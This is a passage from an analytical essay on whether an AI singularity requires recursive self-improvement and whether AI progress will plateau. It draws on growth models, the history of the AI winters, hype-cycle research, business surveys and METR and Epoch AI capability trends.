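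Two or three transitions are very few to extrapolate from. Hanson had 54 data points, and the early ones are guesses about population converted into guesses about output. When he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. A commenter on *does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a model of the same history, doubted that "fancy math" gives more insight than verbal debate when the data are so bad. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the opening of the 2008 article was a bit too bold, and that his last draft had said "might" and "may".

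The mechanism he proposes matters more here than the pattern. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he asks what invention could speed up the whole economy, and rules out anything that improves only one small sector. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10 per cent of American output. Human time is the one thing that is scarce everywhere, and wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. An invention that replaced human labour would therefore affect nearly the whole economy.

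Hanson's preferred candidate was brain emulation, based on a detailed scan of one person's brain. Building the original might cost many billions of dollars, but he estimated that the first copy would cost millions and the millionth thousands or less. Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Factories can make machine workers much faster than families can raise and educate human ones, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. Computing costs, and therefore the cost of these workers, fall faster than the economy grows. And when the economy grows faster, people use computers more, which makes computers improve faster.

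Hanson says the forecast does not depend on how fast machine intelligence increases. Machines that do most important mental tasks as well as people would be enough. Sandberg describes a formal model of Hanson's that gives doubling times of months without assuming that faster growth speeds up technology.

For much of history, people did the same by having more children. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, also in Sandberg's survey, a larger population has more ideas, and the ideas allow it to feed more people. This loop runs to infinity without machines, and population growth roughly followed that course until about 1970. Since then, people in richer countries have had fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much below 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, but that machines able to substitute for human labour could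 remove this limit.

Brain emulation is an especially clear counterexample, because its designers would copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. They might not know how to make the copy more intelligent, and the copy might not know either. Developers have so far made much more progress with trained models, which people and AI systems do know how to improve. This makes Hanson's economy more plausible than it was in 2008, but less likely to arrive without improvements in the machines' design.

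### AI labour that speeds up its own chips

Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting at which modern AI research began. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he noted that several thousand scientists and engineers were halving the cost of computing every four years. If AI systems doubled the effective size of that community, he argued, costs would halve every two years, and the same money would then buy even more artificial scientists.

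*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reduces the idea to its simplest form. AI systems do all the work of improving chips, and run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The doublings take four years in total, as in Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on their own computers.

Taken literally, this breaks down near the end of the four years. After three and a half years, chips are eight times as fast as they were at the start. The tenth doubling finishes about 34 hours before the four years are up, and the eleventh would have to take 17 hours, which is too little time for any factory to switch to a new kind of chip.

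Solomonoff's own model is less abrupt, because it includes a budget. He uses *c* for the size of the scientific community, people and machines together, *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* for the rate of spending on artificial scientists:

- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*: the community grows with spending and with what each dollar buys.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*: the larger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper. The constant *A* is set so that the original community alone would double *x* every four years.

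If one year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the human community has, *c* reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth it takes about twenty-one and a half, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, and that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He instead expected a scientific community a hundred times as large as the human one. He thought its effect would be like receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, computers and the rest of the previous century's inventions in a single year.

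In the equations that the roboticist Hans Moravec later published in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), people add to the world's knowledge at a steady rate while computers add more and more. Growth looks like the ordinary Moore's law for a long time, then turns sharply upward once computers contribute more than people. Moravec assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, but he thought this was "surely too optimistic" because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. The equations still reached infinity under several weaker assumptions, and *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) found that the simplest equation needs only slightly increasing returns to do so.

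The artificial scientists in these models become faster or more numerous, but they don't need better ways of thinking. Solomonoff listed a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement as a separate, earlier milestone, and his equations don't use it. Still, the hardware loop is a poor counterexample to the claim that a singularity depends on recursive self-improvement. By Yampolskiy's test, a system that engineers faster memory for itself is improving itself, and most people would agree that chips are part of an AI system's design. The hardware loop refutes only the narrower claim that AI must rewrite its own software.

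### Revenue that buys computing power

Another loop needs no AI researchers of any kind. Cunningham and colleagues describe it at two scales. In the economy as a whole, more capable AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for more computing power, and developers use that to train more capable AI. A single company can sell access to a model, buy more chips with the revenue and train a larger model by the same recipe, which attracts more customers. Cunningham and colleagues call the company-level effect self-evident and already under way. Economic growth also generates more data, which can improve models too.

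People can do all the research in this loop, and it can even run without new research, because a larger model trained the same way is usually better. The AI only has to do work that customers will pay for. The loop sustains acceleration only if doubling computing power eventually more than doubles output, which is a demanding condition. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop that runs through better algorithms.

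In his 2009 Foresight Institute essay *Singularity, part 3*, J. Storrs Hall argued that a single AI would gain far more by working as an accountant and spending its pay on better machines than by working on itself. He estimated that about 30,000 people were then improving AI, so one more human-level mind would add almost nothing to their efforts. The AI could learn to build better chips, but Intel would also be learning to build better ones.

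Hall then imagines that all 30,000 researchers resign and are replaced by AI copies. The copies run on rented computers, which get cheaper every year, and they improve their own software. In ten years they do the work of about 5 billion people. Hall attributes half of the growth rate to cheaper hardware and half to better software. Without the software improvements, his assumptions would still give a workforce equivalent to about 12 million people, 400 times the original number. This figure assumes that hardware prices fall very fast, and Hall considered his full scenario an upper limit. Still, it suggests how much the workforce could grow by copying workers of a fixed design.

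One of Hall's premises has not held up well. He inferred that AI had no special talent for programming because no AI assistant had made human programmers drastically more productive. AI now writes most of the code at some leading companies, so working on AI may be a better use of an AI's time than accountancy.

### Self-improvement in a wider sense

Defenders of the dependence claim can reply that all these routes are self-improvement in a wider sense. In Kurzweil's account technology improves technology, and in Hanson's the economy makes the machines that make it grow. Some sources already use the term this broadly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies "recursive self-improvement" even to cases where people do almost all the work, and counts the design of faster chips as part of it. Foresight Institute's essay says that human culture, with its writing, printing and scientific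 method, "definitely" improves itself recursively.

This description is mostly right, since accelerating growth usually involves some feedback. But the Industrial Revolution would also fit a claim of dependence in this sense, so we would learn nothing specific about AI from it.

Even the wide version has exceptions. Vinge's biologist needs no loop to produce a first superhuman mind. Sandberg also describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. People hardly notice until it passes through the narrow range between an average person and a genius, and then it surpasses them. People could do all the design work, and the result might still be a break in history.

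A better test of the original claim is to imagine a perfectly enforced law that bars AI systems from working on AI or the chips it runs on, but lets people do so. The hardware loop stops at once. The economic loop and Vinge's biological route continue. Hanson's economy slows somewhat, because only people can improve its computers, but it can still make millions of workers. If Kurzweil's acceleration exists, it should continue too. So these routes need various kinds of feedback, but most don't need AI that redesigns AI.

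Defenders have a more practical answer, which is that machines able to do most mental work could also do AI research, and without such a law their owners would surely have them do it. So from an early stage, Hanson's economy would probably include AI that designs better AI. I. J. Good's loop might even run faster than the others and produce the singularity first. But that would only make self-improving AI the most likely cause of a singularity, while the dependence claim is that it is the only possible cause.

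The remaining dispute is over what counts as a singularity. Hanson defines one as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends and includes the Industrial Revolution, so by his definition a singularity has already happened without self-improving AI. Vinge would require more than an economy full of human-level workers, however fast they were. He called a sped-up human mind only "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. The table lists the nine meanings that Sandberg collected, plus Hanson's, and what each one requires.

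| Meaning of "singularity" | What it requires | Must AI design better AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology as a whole that speeds up its own progress | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better tools that help people make better tools | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that make smarter minds, with strong feedback | Yes, unless enhanced humans do it |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind far beyond ours, from any source | Not by definition, though it may in practice |
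| Prediction horizon | Change too fast, or minds too capable, for people to foresee the results | No |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation, such as a society run by machines or a global superorganism | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection that raises both rewards and instability until a crisis | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth that reaches its fastest rate and then slows | No |
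| Infinite progress | Feedback strong and fast enough to reach infinity in finite time | No, though AI that speeds up its own chips is a leading example |
| Jump to a faster growth mode (Hanson) | An invention that speeds up the whole economy, most likely cheap machine labour | No |

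## The case that AI will follow the usual cycle of breakthrough, hype and plateau

Most routes to a singularity need machines that can do far more mental work than today's, and people have to build those machines first. The cycle claim is a forecast of how that will go. Set out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. Only the ability to improve itself would make AI develop differently from other technologies.
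2. Until AI has that ability, people improve it as they improve anything else, with research, money, and trial and error.
3. Technologies that people improve in this way go through cycles, in which a breakthrough leads to inflated hopes and then to a plateau.

So AI should go through such cycles too, until it can improve itself.

The argument fits common sense. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed the work of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for Jotwell in 2026, puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI in the coming decades will be unlike any earlier technology. But the burden of proof matters less when there is more evidence, and AI has seventy years of history to examine.

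"Plateau" can mean that the best systems stop getting better, that investors lose faith and funding stops growing, or that people and companies stop making more use of the technology. These often happen separately. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1970s, but far more people fly in them. Only the first kind, a plateau in capability, would directly keep AI from reaching the point at which it can improve itself.

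### Whether people improve AI as they improve anything else

The premise that only self-improvement would set AI apart is easy to dispute. Hanson's forecast, for example, rests on the potential for machines to replace human labour across the whole economy. A defender can narrow the premise to say that only self-improvement would change how fast AI itself gets better, even if other features might make its effects unusual. That is more plausible, but it overlooks the possibility that AI could earn enough to fund research on a scale that no other technology has had.

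The second premise makes sense only if "improve itself" means full automation. Under that definition, AI models are tools that people use until the models can do the research alone. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, compares AI models to other tools that help make their successors. For example, chip designers use software that runs faster on better chips, yet chips have not improved at a runaway pace.

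The same essay explains why with an example. A manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets spends $5 million on research that makes the process 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the manufacturer needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. The savings pay for more research, but far too slowly to start a chain reaction.

But chips are a poor example of a plateau. Their progress was never explosive, but Moore's law held for about half a century. According to Hall's essay for the Foresight Institute, the power-to-weight ratio of engines improved exponentially for 300 years. People can evidently keep improving a technology for a very long time without the technology improving itself. Google DeepMind's own capability index, as Decrypt reported in October 2026, has risen at a steady rate while people still steered most of the work.

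The cycle claim therefore depends mainly on its third premise, that a plateau normally follows a breakthrough.

### Two AI winters

AI's own past is the most natural evidence for this, because the field has been through two long slumps, the "AI winters".

Researchers made ambitious promises in AI's early years. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machine translation might be a reality in important fields within three to five years. Narayanan and Kapoor recall in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting hoped ten men could make significant progress in two months. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted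 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years.

Funders lost patience with machine translation first. By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million on it and asked a committee of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess the results. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of anything useful. American funding for the subject almost disappeared for more than a decade.

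In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI that it had commissioned from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. His main technical criticism was that AI programs ran into a "combinatorial explosion". A program that searches through possible moves or plans may do well on a toy problem, but the number of possibilities multiplies with every added step, so on a realistic problem the search never finishes. He wrote that no part of the field had produced discoveries with "the major impact that was then promised". The council withdrew support for AI at all but a few universities. In the United States, Congress had told the Defense Department to fund only research with a clear military purpose, and by 1974 money for AI was hard to find there too.

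The second boom came from expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, began using one called XCON in 1980 to check that customers' orders included all the right parts, with estimated savings of tens of millions of dollars. Japan launched a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers in 1982, and Western governments responded with their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

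At a 1984 meeting of the American AI association, the researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that enthusiasm was out of control and that a "winter" would follow. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for running AI programs, collapsed when cheaper desktop computers caught up with them. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI spending soon afterwards. Expert systems also proved expensive to maintain. XCON had thousands of rules, and engineers had to rewrite a large share of them every year as the company changed its products. Japan's programme ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

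Neural networks, an old idea, ended the long slump. Researchers had worked on them since the 1950s and had a good method for training them by 1986, but the networks needed more data and computing power than anyone had. In 2012 a team from Toronto trained a neural network on two graphics chips made for video games and entered it in ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. Its top five guesses missed the right label 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Funding and researchers moved to neural networks within a few years.

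The winters look different depending on which kind of plateau one has in mind.

| Period | Capability | Investment and expectations | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1966 to 1980 | Search and translation methods stalled on realistic problems; chess programs kept improving | Governments made deep cuts | Little to begin with, but the US Air Force adopted a translation system in 1970 |
| About 1987 to the mid-1990s | Hand-written rules became hard to extend; statistical methods and chess programs improved | The Lisp machine market collapsed and DARPA cut its spending | Companies dropped many expert systems and kept some |

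Chess shows the difference between funding and technical progress most clearly, because players' ratings provide a fairly objective measure of skill. Programs played like ordinary club members in 1967, reached master level in 1983, beat a grandmaster in 1988 and beat the world champion in 1997. AI funding collapsed twice in those thirty years, but chess programs improved steadily, mostly because computers got faster.

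The AI winters are good evidence that expectations and funding can collapse and that a particular method can stop making progress, but weak evidence that AI capability as a whole plateaus. There were also only two of them, and they happened when a handful of government agencies paid for most AI research and a single report could change their minds. Companies with paying customers now fund most of it.

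Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more worrying lesson from the same history. They think AI researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones, as they neglected neural networks for decades. Nearly all leading models of the past decade use one design, the transformer, despite its well-known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If transformers can improve only so far, researchers may be slow to find a replacement, and capability could plateau even if investors remain enthusiastic.

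### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Many technologies follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a limit. The standard equation for it is the logistic equation:

d*P*/d*t* = *rP*(1 − *P*/*K*)

Here *P* is performance, *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. While *P* is a small fraction of *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the equation is almost the same as d*P*/d*t* = *rP*, which describes exponential growth. As *P* approaches *K*, the term in brackets falls towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

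The following table starts all three curves at 1, with *r* set so that the exponential doubles every year.

| Year | Exponential, no ceiling | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.94 | 7.48 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91.2 |

After three years the lowest curve is 6.5 per cent below the exponential, and the middle one is less than 1 per cent below it. Measures of AI capability are much too rough to detect such differences. By the time the curves have clearly separated, the lowest is well on its way to its ceiling. Early data can show how fast something is growing, but they contain almost no information about *K*.

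We can't infer from a few years of rapid growth that AI will keep growing, or from the fact that growth eventually ends that it will end soon. The cycle claim requires AI to plateau before it can do AI research by itself, since a plateau after that point would come too late to matter for the claim.

Some trends also stop without slowing down first. The speed record that an SR-71 Blackbird aircraft set in 1976 still stands, and the clock speeds of computer processors stopped rising in the 2000s after decades of growth. In a post from before the current wave of AI agents, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute both largely to business decisions. Chip makers found higher clock speeds costly and mostly pointless, while airlines cared more about fuel than speed. They thought the scaling of language models might end the same way and that nobody could predict when. However, clock speed is only one measure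 of a computer's performance. Manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip, and computing as a whole kept getting cheaper.

A technology usually keeps improving after one S-curve levels off because a new method starts another. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicts that AI will progress through a series of these curves, as Hall did when he wrote that lasting exponential growth usually takes paradigm shifts. Overall progress won't plateau if each new method takes off before the old one levels off, but it will stall for a decade if a new method arrives ten years late.

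*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicted that generative AI would plateau well short of superhuman ability, and that rapid progress would resume only once developers found ways to add memory and iterative exploration, perhaps by abandoning language models. Developers have since built language-model agents that keep notes, test an approach and try again, and capability did not plateau in the meantime.

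A benchmark that counts correct answers can also create a false plateau, because its scores can't go above 100 per cent and must level off even if the models keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to reaching a false summit in the mountains and seeing the next one.

### Hype cycles and investment booms

The best-known diagram of hype is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research company Gartner, introduced in 1995. In it, some event draws attention to a technology, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". When the technology disappoints, they fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They then recover more slowly, as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity".

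Gartner's hype curve plots expectations, rather than capability, against time. Its "plateau" is the stage at which the technology works and many people use it, not a halt in improvement. A technology could therefore pass through the whole cycle while engineers improved it at a constant rate.

Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in 2023 and in the trough in 2025. Over those two years, the models improved a great deal, spending on them rose, and many more companies started using them.

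Few technologies follow the hype cycle. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, the venture investor Michael Mullany (2016) reviewed the charts of emerging technologies that Gartner had published since 2000. He found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved through the whole cycle even somewhat predictably. More than fifty appeared on the charts in only one year. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also found inconsistencies when they looked for the pattern in Gartner's own databases. The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that disappoint never recover.

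The weakness of these tests is that Gartner's analysts use their judgement to place each technology, and they rename technologies from year to year. A technology that vanishes from the charts may have failed or may just have a new name. But some technologies succeed without a crash, and many never succeed after one, so a fifth of cases is too few to support the claim that technologies *usually* pass through the cycle.

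The economist Carlota Perez offers a more serious theory of booms in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She describes five revolutions since 1771, from mechanised cotton mills to computers, each lasting roughly half a century. In the "installation" period, investors pour money into the new industry and build far more capacity than anyone yet needs. Share prices rise well beyond what profits justify, and a crash follows, as it did after Britain's railway mania in the 1840s and the dot-com boom in 2000. In the "deployment" period after the crash, businesses in the rest of the economy learn to use what the investors paid for.

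In this model, a crash is a plateau in investment, and use of the technology grows fastest afterwards. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of people using the Internet kept rising. Someone who expects an AI bubble to burst can therefore also expect AI to matter more afterwards.

It isn't clear where AI fits into Perez's scheme. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she treats it as a development within the computer revolution that began in 1971, not as the start of a sixth revolution. In that case, the crash her model predicts already happened in 2000, and the model offers no particular forecast for AI. If AI is a new revolution, a crash should still be coming. Because the theory allows both answers, it isn't much use for predicting when AI will plateau.

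### "AI as Normal Technology"

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make the most influential case for treating AI like earlier technologies, without relying on the hype cycle. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the Internet are normal, and predict that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

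They divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms start using the products, and eventually organisations, laws and habits change to fit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest.

Electricity is their main example. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, changed nothing else and gained little. To gain more, they had to redesign whole factories around the production line and train workers differently. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity.

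Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. A widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs in testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which indicated that the doctor already suspected an infection. AI also learns more slowly when it has to practice in the real world. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took over two decades because each round happened on real roads.

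The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes two parts of this limit: developers must wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects (Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). How much it slows capability depends on where AI learns. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies where AI learns as the difference from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Training on problems that a computer can check is much more like AlphaZero's practice than a self-driving car's. A computer can also check much of AI research, but not surgery or management.

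Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether they are right. The essay is often read as a forecast that AI will stall, but they reject this reading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, shortly after many people had found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. They expect the use of AI to grow over a long period, which doesn't require a plateau of any kind.

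The guide also gives self-improvement a smaller role than the cycle claim does. It explains that the limits on AI's power are mostly outside the system, in clinical trials, regulations and organisations, and that an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. On this view, "normal" development would continue even after AI began to improve itself, so the word "until" in the cycle claim would be a mistake.

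In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan sounded a little less sure. He called the framework correct "unless and until" some future discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. A medical treatment, for example, would still need trials that often take ten to fifteen years.

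The keynote also has new evidence on why the use of AI lags behind its capability. Narayanan's team tested models released over about 24 months and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Ordinary benchmarks give the same score to an agent that succeeds every time on 70 per cent of tasks and one that fails unpredictably on any task 30 per cent of the time. A company can hand those 70 per cent of tasks over to the first agent, but somebody has to check everything the second one does. Narayanan says AI translation was close to human parity nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

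In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google's report that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that self-improvement is a crux for Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, but not for them. Both sides could agree on how capable AI will become and still disagree about the next twenty years. The journalist Derek Thompson takes a position between them. According to Kapoor, Thompson agrees that the economic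 figures so far look normal, with average growth and rising employment even in jobs that seemed vulnerable, but considers the risks from AI abnormal.

### What businesses do with AI in 2026

Recent surveys fit the "normal technology" picture quite well. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's questionnaire to 1,719 people in May and June.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
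|---|---|---|
| Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 88% | 89% |
| Organisation is scaling AI across the enterprise | 38% | 44% |
| Large organisation (over $1 billion in revenue) is scaling AI agents | 27% | 40% |
| Smaller organisation is scaling AI agents | 22% | 22% |
| AI has had some effect on operating profit | about 37% | 37% |

The share in the top row has reached 89 per cent and has little room left to grow, which could explain the apparent plateau in use. The second and third rows, which measure how deeply organisations use AI, show clear growth. Agent use has stalled at smaller organisations, at least for a year. The sample isn't typical of business in general, since more than a third of the respondents who gave their employer's size work for companies with over $1 billion in revenue.

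In McKinsey's older figures, the share of organisations using AI plateaued at between 50 and 56 per cent from 2020 to 2023, then jumped to 72 per cent in 2024. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, so business use was flat during some of the fastest progress language models have made. A plateau in use is therefore poor evidence that capability has stopped improving.

Eighty per cent of respondents say that AI has made them personally more productive, but only 37 per cent see any effect on their organisation's operating profit. The share of "high performers", which attribute at least 5 per cent of that profit to AI and call its effect significant, has stayed at about 6 per cent. Narayanan's explanation, drawn from software engineering, is that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of the job, and that deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result take as long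 as before. About a fifth of respondents also say that the running costs of AI have limited their use of it.

Expectations have not fallen along with the money. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, about double the share who now report that it did. In 2026, the share expecting cuts in the coming year rose to 39 per cent. This pattern would fit the rising side of a hype cycle, but it would also fit if respondents were right that AI will lead to cuts and wrong only about when.

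### Borrowing, and how a crash could reach capability

Investors are betting on much larger returns than most businesses have seen so far. The Bank of England's December *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside financing, mostly debt. The Bank judged that American share prices were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. By July 2026 it was warning that valuations in the sector were "more stretched", according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026).

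The Bank of England's December report had already described how a fall in share prices could spread. Debt was quickly becoming a larger source of funding for AI, and AI companies were forming closer links with credit markets and with one another. A sharp fall could therefore cause losses on loans as well as on shares.

These investment conditions make a crash more likely, and a crash would fit both Perez's model and AI's own history. But it could harm AI capability more than the crash of 2000 harmed the Internet, because developers improve their models partly by buying more computing power every year. The infrastructure left behind would also be worth less, because an AI chip falls behind newer ones within a few years, while a railway line or fibre-optic cable is useful for decades.

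The strongest financial argument for a plateau is that disappointing profits could lead lenders to withdraw, which would reduce chip purchases and slow progress before AI can take over the research. The Bank's figures put spending at $5 trillion over five years, an average of $1 trillion a year. If all the outside money disappeared but the companies' own cash flow did not fall, about $500 billion a year would remain. That would still pay for research on a far larger scale than anything that survived the cuts of the 1970s. But the cash flow might also fall, since some of it comes from AI companies that pay their bills with borrowed money.

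## The case that AI progress will not plateau before AI can improve itself

People who expect no such plateau can first argue that ordinary human research doesn't normally lead to one. Their best example is the computer chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many companies have used to train language models, has 80 billion, which is about 35 million times as many, or 25 doublings in 51 years. Engineers used computers to design the chips, but people directed the work throughout.

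### Moore's law as a run of S-curves

Chipmakers needed a long series of techniques to keep this up. They print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. They began with mercury lamps, then moved to lasers with wavelengths of 248 and later 193 nanometres. A planned move to 157 nanometres failed. Chipmakers kept the 193-nanometre lasers, put water between the lens and the chip to sharpen the image, and printed the finest layers in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nanometres, reached mass production only around 2019, more than a decade later than the industry had first planned.

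Each technique followed an S-curve, but together they produced nearly steady exponential growth. Suppose each technique can improve chips tenfold before it levels off. A tenfold improvement is about 3.3 doublings, so engineers need a new technique every 6.6 years to keep doubling every two years, and seven or eight techniques in a row produce the 35-million-fold increase. If every technique arrives two years late, the average doubling time rises from 2 years to 2.6. During one of those two-year pauses, an observer might reasonably think that Moore's law had ended.

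One famous success doesn't make the pattern typical. Airliners, for example, stopped getting faster. Chipmakers also had to hire more researchers and build more expensive factories for each generation of chips, and they could afford this only because customers kept buying.

### Reasoning models as a second curve

AI development has shifted from an older technique to a newer one at least once. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, developers got most of their gains by training larger networks on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps, became widely useful in 2025.

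The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a real break in the trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of ability and checking how well each predicted the later data. Across three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for each kind of model. Another of the eight curves goes to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. It wasn't the best predictor overall, but several accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so the data don't determine the exact shape of the growth.

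The cause of the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the index to April 2024, five months before o1. Developers changed several things around that time, including how much computing power a model uses to answer a question. Agents also don't appear as a third curve, since a single straight line fits the record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, when agents went from a novelty to a normal way of working. So the index gives good evidence that AI has changed curves once, a much shorter history than that of chips.

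### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely quoted record of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the measure of a task's difficulty. A model then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

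*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the odds on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

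METR first reported in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated. METR (2026) found the same doubling time over the whole period, 196 days, but only 131 days for models released since 2023 (165 on the old tasks) and 89 days for those released since 2024 (109 on the old tasks). Part of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from the choice of tasks, but most of it also appeared on the old tasks. In June 2026 Anthropic put the current doubling time at roughly four months.

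| Model | Release | METR's time horizon | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 155.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | none published |
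| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | 161.1 |

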